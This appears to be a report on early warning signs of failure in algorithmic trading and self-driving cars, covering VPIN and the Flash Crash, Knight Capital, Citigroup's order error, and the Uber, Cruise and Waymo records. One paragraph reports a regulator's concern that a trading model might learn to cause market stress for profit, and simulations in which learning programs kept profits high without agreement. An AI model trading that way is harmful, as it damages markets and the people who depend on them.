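Here α is the probability that some news arrives in a given period, μ is the rate at which informed traders then send orders, and ε is the rate at which uninformed traders buy and, separately, the rate at which they sell. Nobody can observe these quantities directly. But αμ is roughly the expected gap between buying and selling, and the denominator is the expected total volume. VPIN therefore replaces both with things that can be counted:

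VPIN = (sum of |V<sub>S</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>| over *n* buckets) / (*nV*).

Each bucket contains the same volume of trading, *V*, however long it takes to fill. V<sub>B</sub> is the volume in the bucket from trades that buyers initiated, and V<sub>S</sub> is the volume from trades that sellers initiated. Easley and colleagues set *V* to one fiftieth of an average day's volume and average over 50 buckets. VPIN is 0 if every bucket is balanced and 1 if every bucket is entirely one-sided.

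Here is an invented example with five buckets of 40,000 contracts.

| Bucket | Buyer-initiated | Seller-initiated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 28,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 |

The gaps add up to 80,000 and the volume to 200,000, so VPIN is 0.40. If the next bucket has 4,000 buys and 36,000 sells, it replaces bucket 1, the gaps add up to 108,000, and VPIN rises to 0.54. VPIN updates each time a bucket fills, so it updates more often when trading is heavy. On May 6 it updated 137 times instead of the usual 50.

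The hard part is determining whether a buyer or a seller initiated each trade. Easley and colleagues first used a version of the "tick rule", which labels a whole minute's volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. They later split each minute's volume according to the size of the price change. Half the volume counts as buying if the price doesn't move, and 84% does if it rises by one standard deviation.

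In a 2011 article the three wrote that VPIN reached the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m. on May 6, two minutes before the crash began. Their 2012 paper makes a different claim, that VPIN was at an extreme level, meaning higher than 90% of readings, at least two hours before the crash. They found this under each of three ways of classifying trades. They suggest that regulators could use VPIN to slow or halt trading.

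One reading in ten will exceed a threshold set at the 90th percentile. The percentiles also came from the whole sample, which ran to June 2011, so nobody could have calculated them on the day of the crash. Easley and colleagues answer this second point reasonably well by showing that the distribution of VPIN was almost the same before and after the crash.

### The dispute over VPIN

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rebuilt the original VPIN measure from complete trading records for January 2008 to July 2010. VPIN rose through the day, from below 0.40 to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had exceeded 0.53 on 26 earlier days, 4.3% of the total, or about once a month. It set its record only after the crash. The result depends slightly on where the first bucket starts, so they repeated the calculation from 400 starting points. VPIN did not reach a record before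 the crash in any of them.

Under the method in the opening section, an alarm set at 0.53 would have sounded on 27 days and been right once, a positive predictive value of about 4%. With the newer way of splitting volume, an alarm would have sounded on 49 days before the crash, and the predictive value would have been 2%. A value of 4% is far above the base rate of one crash in about 600 days, but the comparison is biased in VPIN's favor because the threshold is VPIN's value on the day of the crash. Halting the market every month in response to such an alarm would be absurd, but a market maker might still find it worthwhile to cut its holdings a little on those days.

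Andersen and Bondarenko's deeper objection is that VPIN largely measures how busy the market is. Suppose trading is quiet, at 4,000 contracts a minute, so a bucket of 40,000 takes ten minutes to fill. If the price rises in six of those minutes and falls in four, the tick rule counts 24,000 buys and 16,000 sells, a gap of 20%. Now suppose 40,000 contracts trade in one minute. The rule counts them all as buys or all as sells, so the gap is 100% even if trading was balanced. This happened between 2:40 and 2:55 p.m. on May 6, when buckets filled in less than a minute. VPIN soared, and so did versions that Andersen and Bondarenko had built without information about the direction of trades.

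They grant that one-sided orders may themselves cause heavy trading, so the mechanical link doesn't prove that VPIN is uninformative. The proper test is whether VPIN predicts anything that volume and volatility don't. *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) found that VPIN added nothing to forecasts of volatility after controlling for both.

One of Andersen and Bondarenko's own measures, which records whether buying or selling is greater, looks more promising than VPIN. VPIN ignores the direction, so random gaps between buying and selling add up instead of cancelling. Their measure showed a shift towards selling from about 1:00 p.m. and a striking jump just after 2:00 p.m., half an hour before the crash. They warn that it may only reflect price falls that have already happened, and they did not test it on other days.

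Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that the critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supports VPIN. Easley and colleagues had already moved to the newer way of splitting volume, and the critics' first results mostly concerned the old one. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found support for VPIN in about 100 futures contracts. When it was above its 99th percentile, volatility afterwards was higher than average 93% of the time. However, they had tried 16,000 combinations of settings, and above-average volatility is easy to predict because volatile markets tend to stay volatile for a while.

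The critics then tested the newer method against a more accurate record of who had initiated each trade. Andersen and Bondarenko (2015) report in *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* that the method classified trades less accurately than the simple tick rule. Its errors also grew with volatility, because a large price move makes the formula assign nearly all the volume to one side. They conclude that VPIN predicts volatility only because of these errors.

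The critics' argument about the crash is more convincing. When they recalculated VPIN, they did not find the claimed record high before the crash, and the later claim is too loose to provide much of a warning. VPIN may still help trading firms manage risk, which is less demanding than warning of a crash. The US safeguards introduced since 2010 for individual shares respond to price moves and do not use VPIN.

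### Counting very fast price spikes

A rise in the number of tiny crashes may also warn of a large one. In 2013 a team led by the physicist Neil Johnson reported 18,520 sudden price drops and jumps in US shares between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Each moved a price by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds, too fast for a person to react, with at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction. The team found that these events became more frequent before the 2008 financial crisis, especially in bank shares, and suggested that they arise when many fast programs use the same strategies.

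If so, a rising count could indicate growing fragility. But the study reports a count, not a rate, and electronic trading expanded rapidly over those years. Volatility was also much higher in 2008, so a move of 0.8% was less unusual. The Flash Crash and the financial crisis don't help much in choosing a threshold, since each happened only once.

Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon offered a more mundane explanation. US rules generally require a broker to respect the best price shown on any exchange, but they don't protect the less attractive offers queued behind it. A trader using an intermarket sweep order can take the best price on every exchange and at the same time trade through the queue on one of them. The price on that exchange then jumps, though better offers may remain elsewhere.

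Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 such events in the four most volatile months of the period and traced about two thirds to sweep orders. One impatient trader and a gap in the rules are enough to cause an event of that kind, so the count is weak evidence about how programs interact. Crowding could still explain some of the other events, or why the order queues were so thin. At present, the count is better evidence about the design of the order rules than about future crashes.

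### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written software to take part. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter had stopped the function once it filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody checked whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 a technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check.

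When trading opened at 9:30 a.m., orders reaching the eighth server activated Power Peg, which had no working counter. In response to 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market and bought or sold 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. After about 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It first announced a loss of $440 million, but the total was more than $460 million.

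The first sign had come at 8:01 a.m., when the system began sending a group of employees automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read messages of this type.

Knight had a broader warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to produce real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could also send wrong orders. Its screen for monitoring financial risk did not show each account's limits, could not stop orders and lagged when trading was heavy. The account that filled up on August 1 had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could halt trading.

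The SEC's market access rule should have prevented this. Since July 2011, it had required brokers, including Knight, to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls that year and concluded that it complied, but they mostly checked that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the order router failed. The chief executive's annual certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel.

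### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of share-index units instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large banks, each reconstructed what followed in a *Final Notice* (2024).

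The trader checked one field, which should have shown the order's value. Because a data feed was down, the system used a price of −1 and displayed minus 58 million, which resembled the expected number. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft warnings. One soft warning was supposed to flag the basket's total value, but without the data feed it showed only that the total was unavailable, and it was at the bottom of the list. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through them.

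The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up then showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls stopped or suspended most of the rest, but in about 14 minutes Citigroup's program sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. One index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10 a.m. Citigroup lost $48 million.

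Of the two teams that were supposed to be watching, the one that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a colleague 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

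Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, a safeguard that the equivalent desk in New York had used since May 2013. The London desk got one 11 days after the error.

Unlike Knight, Citigroup had spent years documenting its weaknesses, and its auditors scored its controls as they went:

| Audit | Controls rated effective |
|---|---|
| The London desk's business line, June 2018 | 79% |
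| Electronic trading, June 2018 | 78% |
| Trading desks in the US and UK, August 2020 | 66% |
| Electronic execution, November 2020 | 67% |
| The London desk's business line, November 2020 | 61% |

The closest comparison is between the two audits of the same business line. In 2018 the auditors tested 19 controls and found 15 effective. In 2020 they tested 31 and found 61%, or 19, effective. The number of effective controls rose while their share fell from 79% to 61%, the same pattern as with validation coverage. The auditors may have looked harder the second time, and it isn't clear from the regulators' notices whether the controls were comparable.

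The August 2020 audit found that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft warnings in two order systems, including the one that produced the 711 warnings. It added that this could lead to erroneous orders and disrupt the market. Three months later, another trader on the London desk closed a pop-up warning of a real problem, and explained that traders often saw it because of issues with market data.

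In May 2021 a bug disabled Citigroup's check for duplicate orders, and the bank sent more than a million orders for a single company's stock before its staff stopped them. The exchange noticed the problem before the bank did. Traders in another part of the equities business had also changed a limit on order size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, though only 31 of those changes raised the limit.

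The PRA repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls between 2018 and January 2022. It also acknowledged progress, and the bank fixed most of the problems its auditors had found. In May 2024 the two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) described the PRA's fine as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Rules before and after the failures

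| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | SEC proposes the market access rule |
| May 2010 | Flash Crash |
| June 2010 | Exchanges begin to pause trading in single shares after sharp moves |
| November 2010 | SEC adopts the market access rule |
| July 2011 | First deadline for complying with it |
| August 2012 | Knight's failure |
| April 2013 | Price bands begin |
| November 2014 | SEC adopts system rules for exchanges |
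| January 2018 | EU rules on algorithmic trading apply, including in Britain |
| May 2022 | Citigroup's error |

Price bands, officially "limit up-limit down", block trades too far from a share's recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. They directly address the penny trades of 2010 but were introduced almost three years later. Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other central institutions to test their technology and report failures, came more than two years after Knight's collapse and doesn't cover brokers such as Knight.

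Rules sometimes came before the failures in the table. The SEC had proposed the market access rule before the Flash Crash, and it was in force a year before Knight failed. The European rules were more than four years old when Citigroup's trader mistyped the order. Knight and Citigroup both broke existing rules, so a count of rules would have suggested that oversight was keeping up. The number of firms tested for compliance would have been a better measure. The SEC brought its first case under the market access rule 27 months after the first compliance deadline, and only because Knight had already lost its money.

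### Trading controls and AI in 2025 and 2026

Supervisors have kept finding similar weaknesses. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of firms that trade with their own money using algorithms. It found that controls had improved since its last review in 2018, but some firms still had gaps in their testing, their annual self-assessments and their surveillance for market abuse. FINRA, the industry body that polices American brokers, has repeatedly reported brokers whose order limits were too loose or had no documented justification.

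Two Sigma, an American investment firm that trades with computer models, is the clearest recent case of an ignored warning. In January 2025 the SEC announced that employees had known by March 2019 that the firm's models were vulnerable to unauthorised changes, but the firm did not properly address the problem until August 2023. In the meantime an employee altered more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid clients $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties. The lead time was about four years, and the problem was who could change the models, not how they worked.

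Order limits weren't designed to catch the risks of AI that learns its own trading strategy, since each order could be of normal size and price. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models could all sell at once in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, learning programs came to trade in ways that kept profits above the competitive level without any agreement between them. This gives some support to the general concern, but simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, and no supervisor has publicly attributed a crash to this kind of learning.

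In the United States, by contrast, the SEC withdrew a batch of proposed rules in June 2025, including one to extend its system rules to the largest brokers and another on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology. Anand and colleagues report that by October 2026 supervisors were questioning banks about autonomous systems in general. Those questions have not yet led to published findings about trading.

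### How much notice the warnings gave

| Warning | Who could see it | Notice before the harm | Same sign without disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPIN above 0.53 | Anyone with futures data | Minutes | Yes, on 26 earlier days |
| Knight's error emails | Knight's staff | 89 minutes | Unknown |
| Knight's test-data loss | Knight's managers | 10 months | Unknown |
| Citigroup's pop-up | The trader | Seconds | Yes, traders often saw such pop-ups |
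| Citigroup's audit of overrides | Citigroup | 21 months | Probably |
| PRA letter on missing pre-trade checks | Citigroup and the PRA | 17 months | Yes, at other firms |

The emails at Knight were probably the best of these warnings, although the SEC's order does not give the number of similar messages that arrived on ordinary days. They named a function that nobody had used for nine years. An alarm triggered by any mention of retired code would rarely have gone off, and 89 minutes was plenty of time to disconnect one server. Citigroup's 711 warnings were accurate but nearly useless, because they arrived as one list and the trader could dismiss most of them with a click.

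The slower warnings are harder to score. In August 2020 the PRA wrote to all the firms concerned about weaknesses it had found across the market, including too few automatic blocks on large trades. Most of those firms have had no error close to the scale of Citigroup's. Weak controls therefore flag many firms that never have a major public accident, and an audit score of 61% cannot predict which of them will have a $444 billion one. But installing a missing limit costs little, so acting on these warnings can be justified even if their positive predictive value is low.

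Outsiders could not see the warnings inside the firms at the time. The emails became public 14 months after Knight's loss, and Citigroup's audit scores two years after its error. Small incidents, such as Knight's $7.5 million loss and Citigroup's million duplicate orders, could serve as an early indicator for a supervisor that collected them from every firm. In January 2022, three months before the $444 billion order, the PRA told Citigroup that it had failed to address an earlier request to use its own history of errors and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first.

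## Uber, Cruise and Waymo: disengagements, permits and crash reports

California has collected reports of near misses from self-driving car companies for about a decade. Companies had to log a "disengagement" whenever a test car's software failed or the driver had to take over for safety, then report the year's total and the miles driven to the state. In theory this is a very good leading indicator, because disengagements are common long before anyone gets hurt and can be expressed as a rate per mile. The measure pointed to trouble at Uber a year before one of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona. But it also showed Cruise performing far better than its rival Waymo in the last annual report before Cruise lost its permit.

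### What companies have to report

A 2012 California law allowed companies to test self-driving cars with a driver on board, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for such tests in 2014. In April 2018 the DMV added permits for testing without a driver and for deployment, which lets a company offer its service to the public. A company that carries passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. The DMV has let only six companies test without a driver and only three deploy driverless cars.

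Under the 2018 rules, companies reported disengagements only for cars they were testing. They stopped reporting them once the cars moved to a deployment permit, which left the state with the least information about these cars even though they carried the most people.

Companies also had to report collisions involving test cars within ten days. Because California has data on both collisions and miles driven, researchers can calculate collisions per mile. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate as a benchmark for counts based on press reports.

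The federal record began in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since June 16, 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag, or hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated cars, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Companies report less severe crashes monthly, and the 2025 version generally leaves out those with damage of $1,000 or less. The order expires three years after it was issued unless NHTSA renews it.

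Because of the new threshold, a fall in reports after June 2025 is not evidence of safer cars. The reports alone also can't be used to calculate crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the reports, warns that companies don't have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of what happened in a crash.

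### Uber in Arizona, 2017 and 2018

Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco in December 2016 without a state permit. On the first day, one ran a red light. Uber blamed the human driver, but The New York Times later reported that the car had been driving itself. After California stopped the tests, Uber sent some of the cars to Arizona, where companies did not have to publish anything about how their cars performed.

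*Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* (Anand, BuzzFeed News, March 2017) described a leaked report on one week of Uber's Arizona tests. The cars averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions on one route and 1.3 miles on the other. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, had reported 124 disengagements in 636,000 miles in California, or about one every 5,100 miles.

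This comparison overstates Waymo's lead, because Waymo left out many thousands of takeovers a year that it considered routine, while Uber's figure could include the driver taking the wheel at the end of a trip. If Waymo had 10,000 routine takeovers, its cars went about 64 miles between takeovers of any kind. Uber would then have looked 50 to 100 times worse than Waymo, rather than several thousand times worse.

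By March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention, according to company documents described in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). People often misquote this target as Uber's actual rate. Waymo's cars went nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California, and Lee (2018) gives 1,250 for Cruise, which belonged to General Motors.

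On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At the time, it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a person outside a crosswalk. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and to rely on the operator to step in.

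The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but it shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and the braking system avoided a collision in 17. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause.

Fewer disengagements may have contributed to the problem by giving operators less reason to watch the road. An operator had to pay attention when an Uber car needed help every mile. At 45 mph, a car that needs help every 13 miles leaves the operator with nothing to do for about 17 minutes. The operator in Tempe last took control 19 minutes before the crash. Test cars can therefore become more dangerous as the software improves, until it is good enough to drive without an operator.

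That made it a bad time for Uber to cut its test crews from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB found that Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018, although it rarely checked the camera footage. The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department.

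Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, emailed a warning to seven executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his claim that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February".

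Uber's own records list 37 crashes and incidents while the software was driving between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month, whereas Miller's email implies about 14 in February alone. Miller may have included minor scrapes and cars that people were driving. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind, and in two a pedestrian vandalised it while it was stopped. The Uber car hit something in only the other two, and in one of those it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic.

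The leaked takeover rate gave the public a year's warning. Uber had five months' warning from its own decision on operators and five days' warning from the email. Morris (2018) points out in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Arizona's government had the same news stories as everyone else. But the state didn't act until the governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the death.

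### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise reported nine disengagements to the DMV for 2022 in about 863,000 miles with a test driver on board, or one every 96,000 miles. Waymo, which now dominates the industry, had one every 17,000 miles, so Cruise did more than five times better on the measure that had exposed Uber. In April 2023 Cruise also published a comparison of its first million driverless miles with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, in which its cars had 54% fewer collisions.

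City officials reported that driverless cars were stopping in the middle of the street, sometimes for hours. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the utilities commission to reject Waymo's request to expand its paid service. It cited 911 calls about cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. By August the fire department had logged 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way, involving both Cruise and Waymo.

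On August 10, 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. Within days, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, so it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran into her and stopped. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, partly because, it said, Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its crash reports to NHTSA, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

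Disengagement counts missed this partly because the 2022 figure came from cars with a test driver, who takes over before a problem gets worse, whereas the cars that upset the fire department had nobody inside. A confused driverless car stops and waits for help, which the old rules usually did not count as a disengagement. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's remote staff had to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, said they were assisting the cars 2% to 4% of the time. Suggesting a route remotely is a smaller intervention than grabbing the wheel, so these figures are not comparable with Uber's, but they make 96,000 miles seem much less impressive.

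Companies also decided which takeovers were needed for safety and where to test, so a firm could improve its rate by driving on easier streets. A disengagement only happens when the software or the driver detects a problem. Cruise's software did not detect the woman under the car, and it followed its rule for pulling over after a collision.

Uber's cars needed help every mile, which is bad under any definition of a disengagement. Disengagement rates are good for identifying software that is nowhere near ready, but they are little help in judging which of two fairly good systems is safer.

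### What California changed in 2026

On April 28, 2026, the DMV finished the largest revision of its rules since 2018 and abolished disengagement reports. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking during tests, miles travelled, and every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. Reports of these stops must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. The requirements also cover deployed cars, except for the braking reports.

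These reports of stranded cars would have flagged Cruise in 2023. The DMV had previously learned of strandings from social media and the news. But the reports would often have flagged Waymo too. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and a city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. Activists have also stranded cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, so a raw count will include some strandings caused by sabotage.

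The DMV can now limit a company's fleet, hours or area without suspending its permit. Previously, it had to ask Cruise to accept similar limits voluntarily. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes a minimum of 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars at each stage, and a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe. The utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxis have not changed (Covington, 2026).

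### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Neither 50,000 test miles nor the record of any fleet before Waymo's could show much about deaths, because deaths are rare even with human drivers. Suppose a fleet kills people at a true rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is

e<sup>−*rn*</sup>.

This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. So after *n* miles with no deaths, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

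Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this rule to self-driving cars in 2016. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 275 million miles.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a one in 20 chance of passing the test. Even a fleet that was 80% safer would pass only 55% of the time. The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two.

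| Fleet | Miles | Deaths | 95% upper limit, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber tests, to March 2018 | about 3 million | 1 | 158 |
| Cruise driverless, to October 2023 | about 5 million | 0 | 60 |
| Tesla robotaxi, to January 2026 | about 0.8 million | 0 | 375 |
| Waymo driverless, to June 2026 | 270 million | 2 | 2.3 |
| US drivers, the benchmark | | | 1.09 (actual rate) |

In 2023, Cruise's driverless cars had never killed anyone, but their true death rate could have been up to 55 times the human one. Uber's single death was more informative. A fleet with the average human death rate would have had only about a 3% chance of a death in 3 million miles, so the crash was decent evidence that Uber's test cars were less safe than ordinary drivers.

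Waymo is the only company that has certainly driven 275 million driverless miles. Its total passed 270 million at the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company adds 50 million miles a quarter, and at that rate it would have reached 275 million in early July. The nearest competitor is probably Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, which had reported 140 million driverless kilometres (87 million miles) by the autumn of 2025.

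Waymo has reached the mileage, but without a clean record. Between 2021 and June 2026, companies reported two deaths to NHTSA in crashes involving self-driving cars. Both appear to have involved Waymo cars hit by someone else. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist struck the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist.

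Human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance, so deaths alone don't yet show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than an average driver. If its total stayed at two deaths, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to bring the upper limit on its death rate below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which would take until early 2028 at the current pace. Excluding deaths that Waymo didn't cause would lower the limit to about the human rate, but a fair comparison would also have to exclude deaths that human drivers were involved in but didn't cause.

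The benchmark isn't perfect either, because it covers the whole country, including fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal than in the cities Waymo serves. It also changes from year to year. For example, 238 million miles without a death would have been enough at the 2023 rate of 1.26.

### Waymo's crash rate

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so injury data can show much sooner whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 270 million miles, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with an expected 1,026 for human drivers. The estimate of 185 is consistent with the 218 injury crashes that all self-driving companies together have reported to NHTSA since 2021.

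Waymo's safety hub shows 94% fewer serious-injury crashes up to March 2026, or 47 fewer, which works out at three instead of 50. Three is small enough that luck could have lowered it, but if the underlying figure were nearer nine, the reduction would still be over 80%.

These are Waymo's own calculations, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer-reviewed and included work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

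Empty cars probably explain little of Waymo's lower injury rate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state now carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving any better. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, a measure that depends much less on who is inside.

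Waymo is a good test of which warning signs raise false alarms. Its driverless rides in California rose from over a million a month in September 2025 to 1.53 million in September 2026. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while the rate per mile fell. Anyone relying on the speed of growth or crash counts would have flagged the fleet with by far the best safety evidence.

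An overall rate can also hide a problem in one place. Austin was the exception to the favourable results in the insurance institute's study (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026). The city accounted for about 7% of Waymo's miles up to March 2026, so if the crash rate there had tripled, the rate for the whole fleet would have risen by only about 14%.

### The school buses

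American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation that October. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which the car stopped and then set off again while a student was crossing. Atlanta schools recorded six.

Waymo told NHTSA it had finished updating the software on every affected car by November 17, 2025, and in December it filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour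 des infractions* (2026) reports that the query covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

The violations don't establish that Waymo is worse than people at stopping for school buses. Surveys of school bus drivers suggest that American motorists illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year, and nobody has published how often Waymo's cars encounter one. But a fault in Waymo's software affects thousands of cars at once, unlike a single driver's mistake. Waymo reported that it had fixed the fault, but NHTSA's count suggests it had not.

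None of these violations appeared in Waymo's crash statistics, because the cars did not hit anyone. A low crash rate is good evidence about common kinds of crash, but cars could drive past stopped school buses for a long time before one killed a child, and a single death would barely change the rate. In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries.

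### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. The news site Electrek counted 14 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA by mid-January 2026. It estimated from Tesla's financial reports that the robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles, which works out to about one crash every 57,000 miles. These figures exclude Tesla's driver-assistance system for private cars, whose owners remain responsible for the driving.

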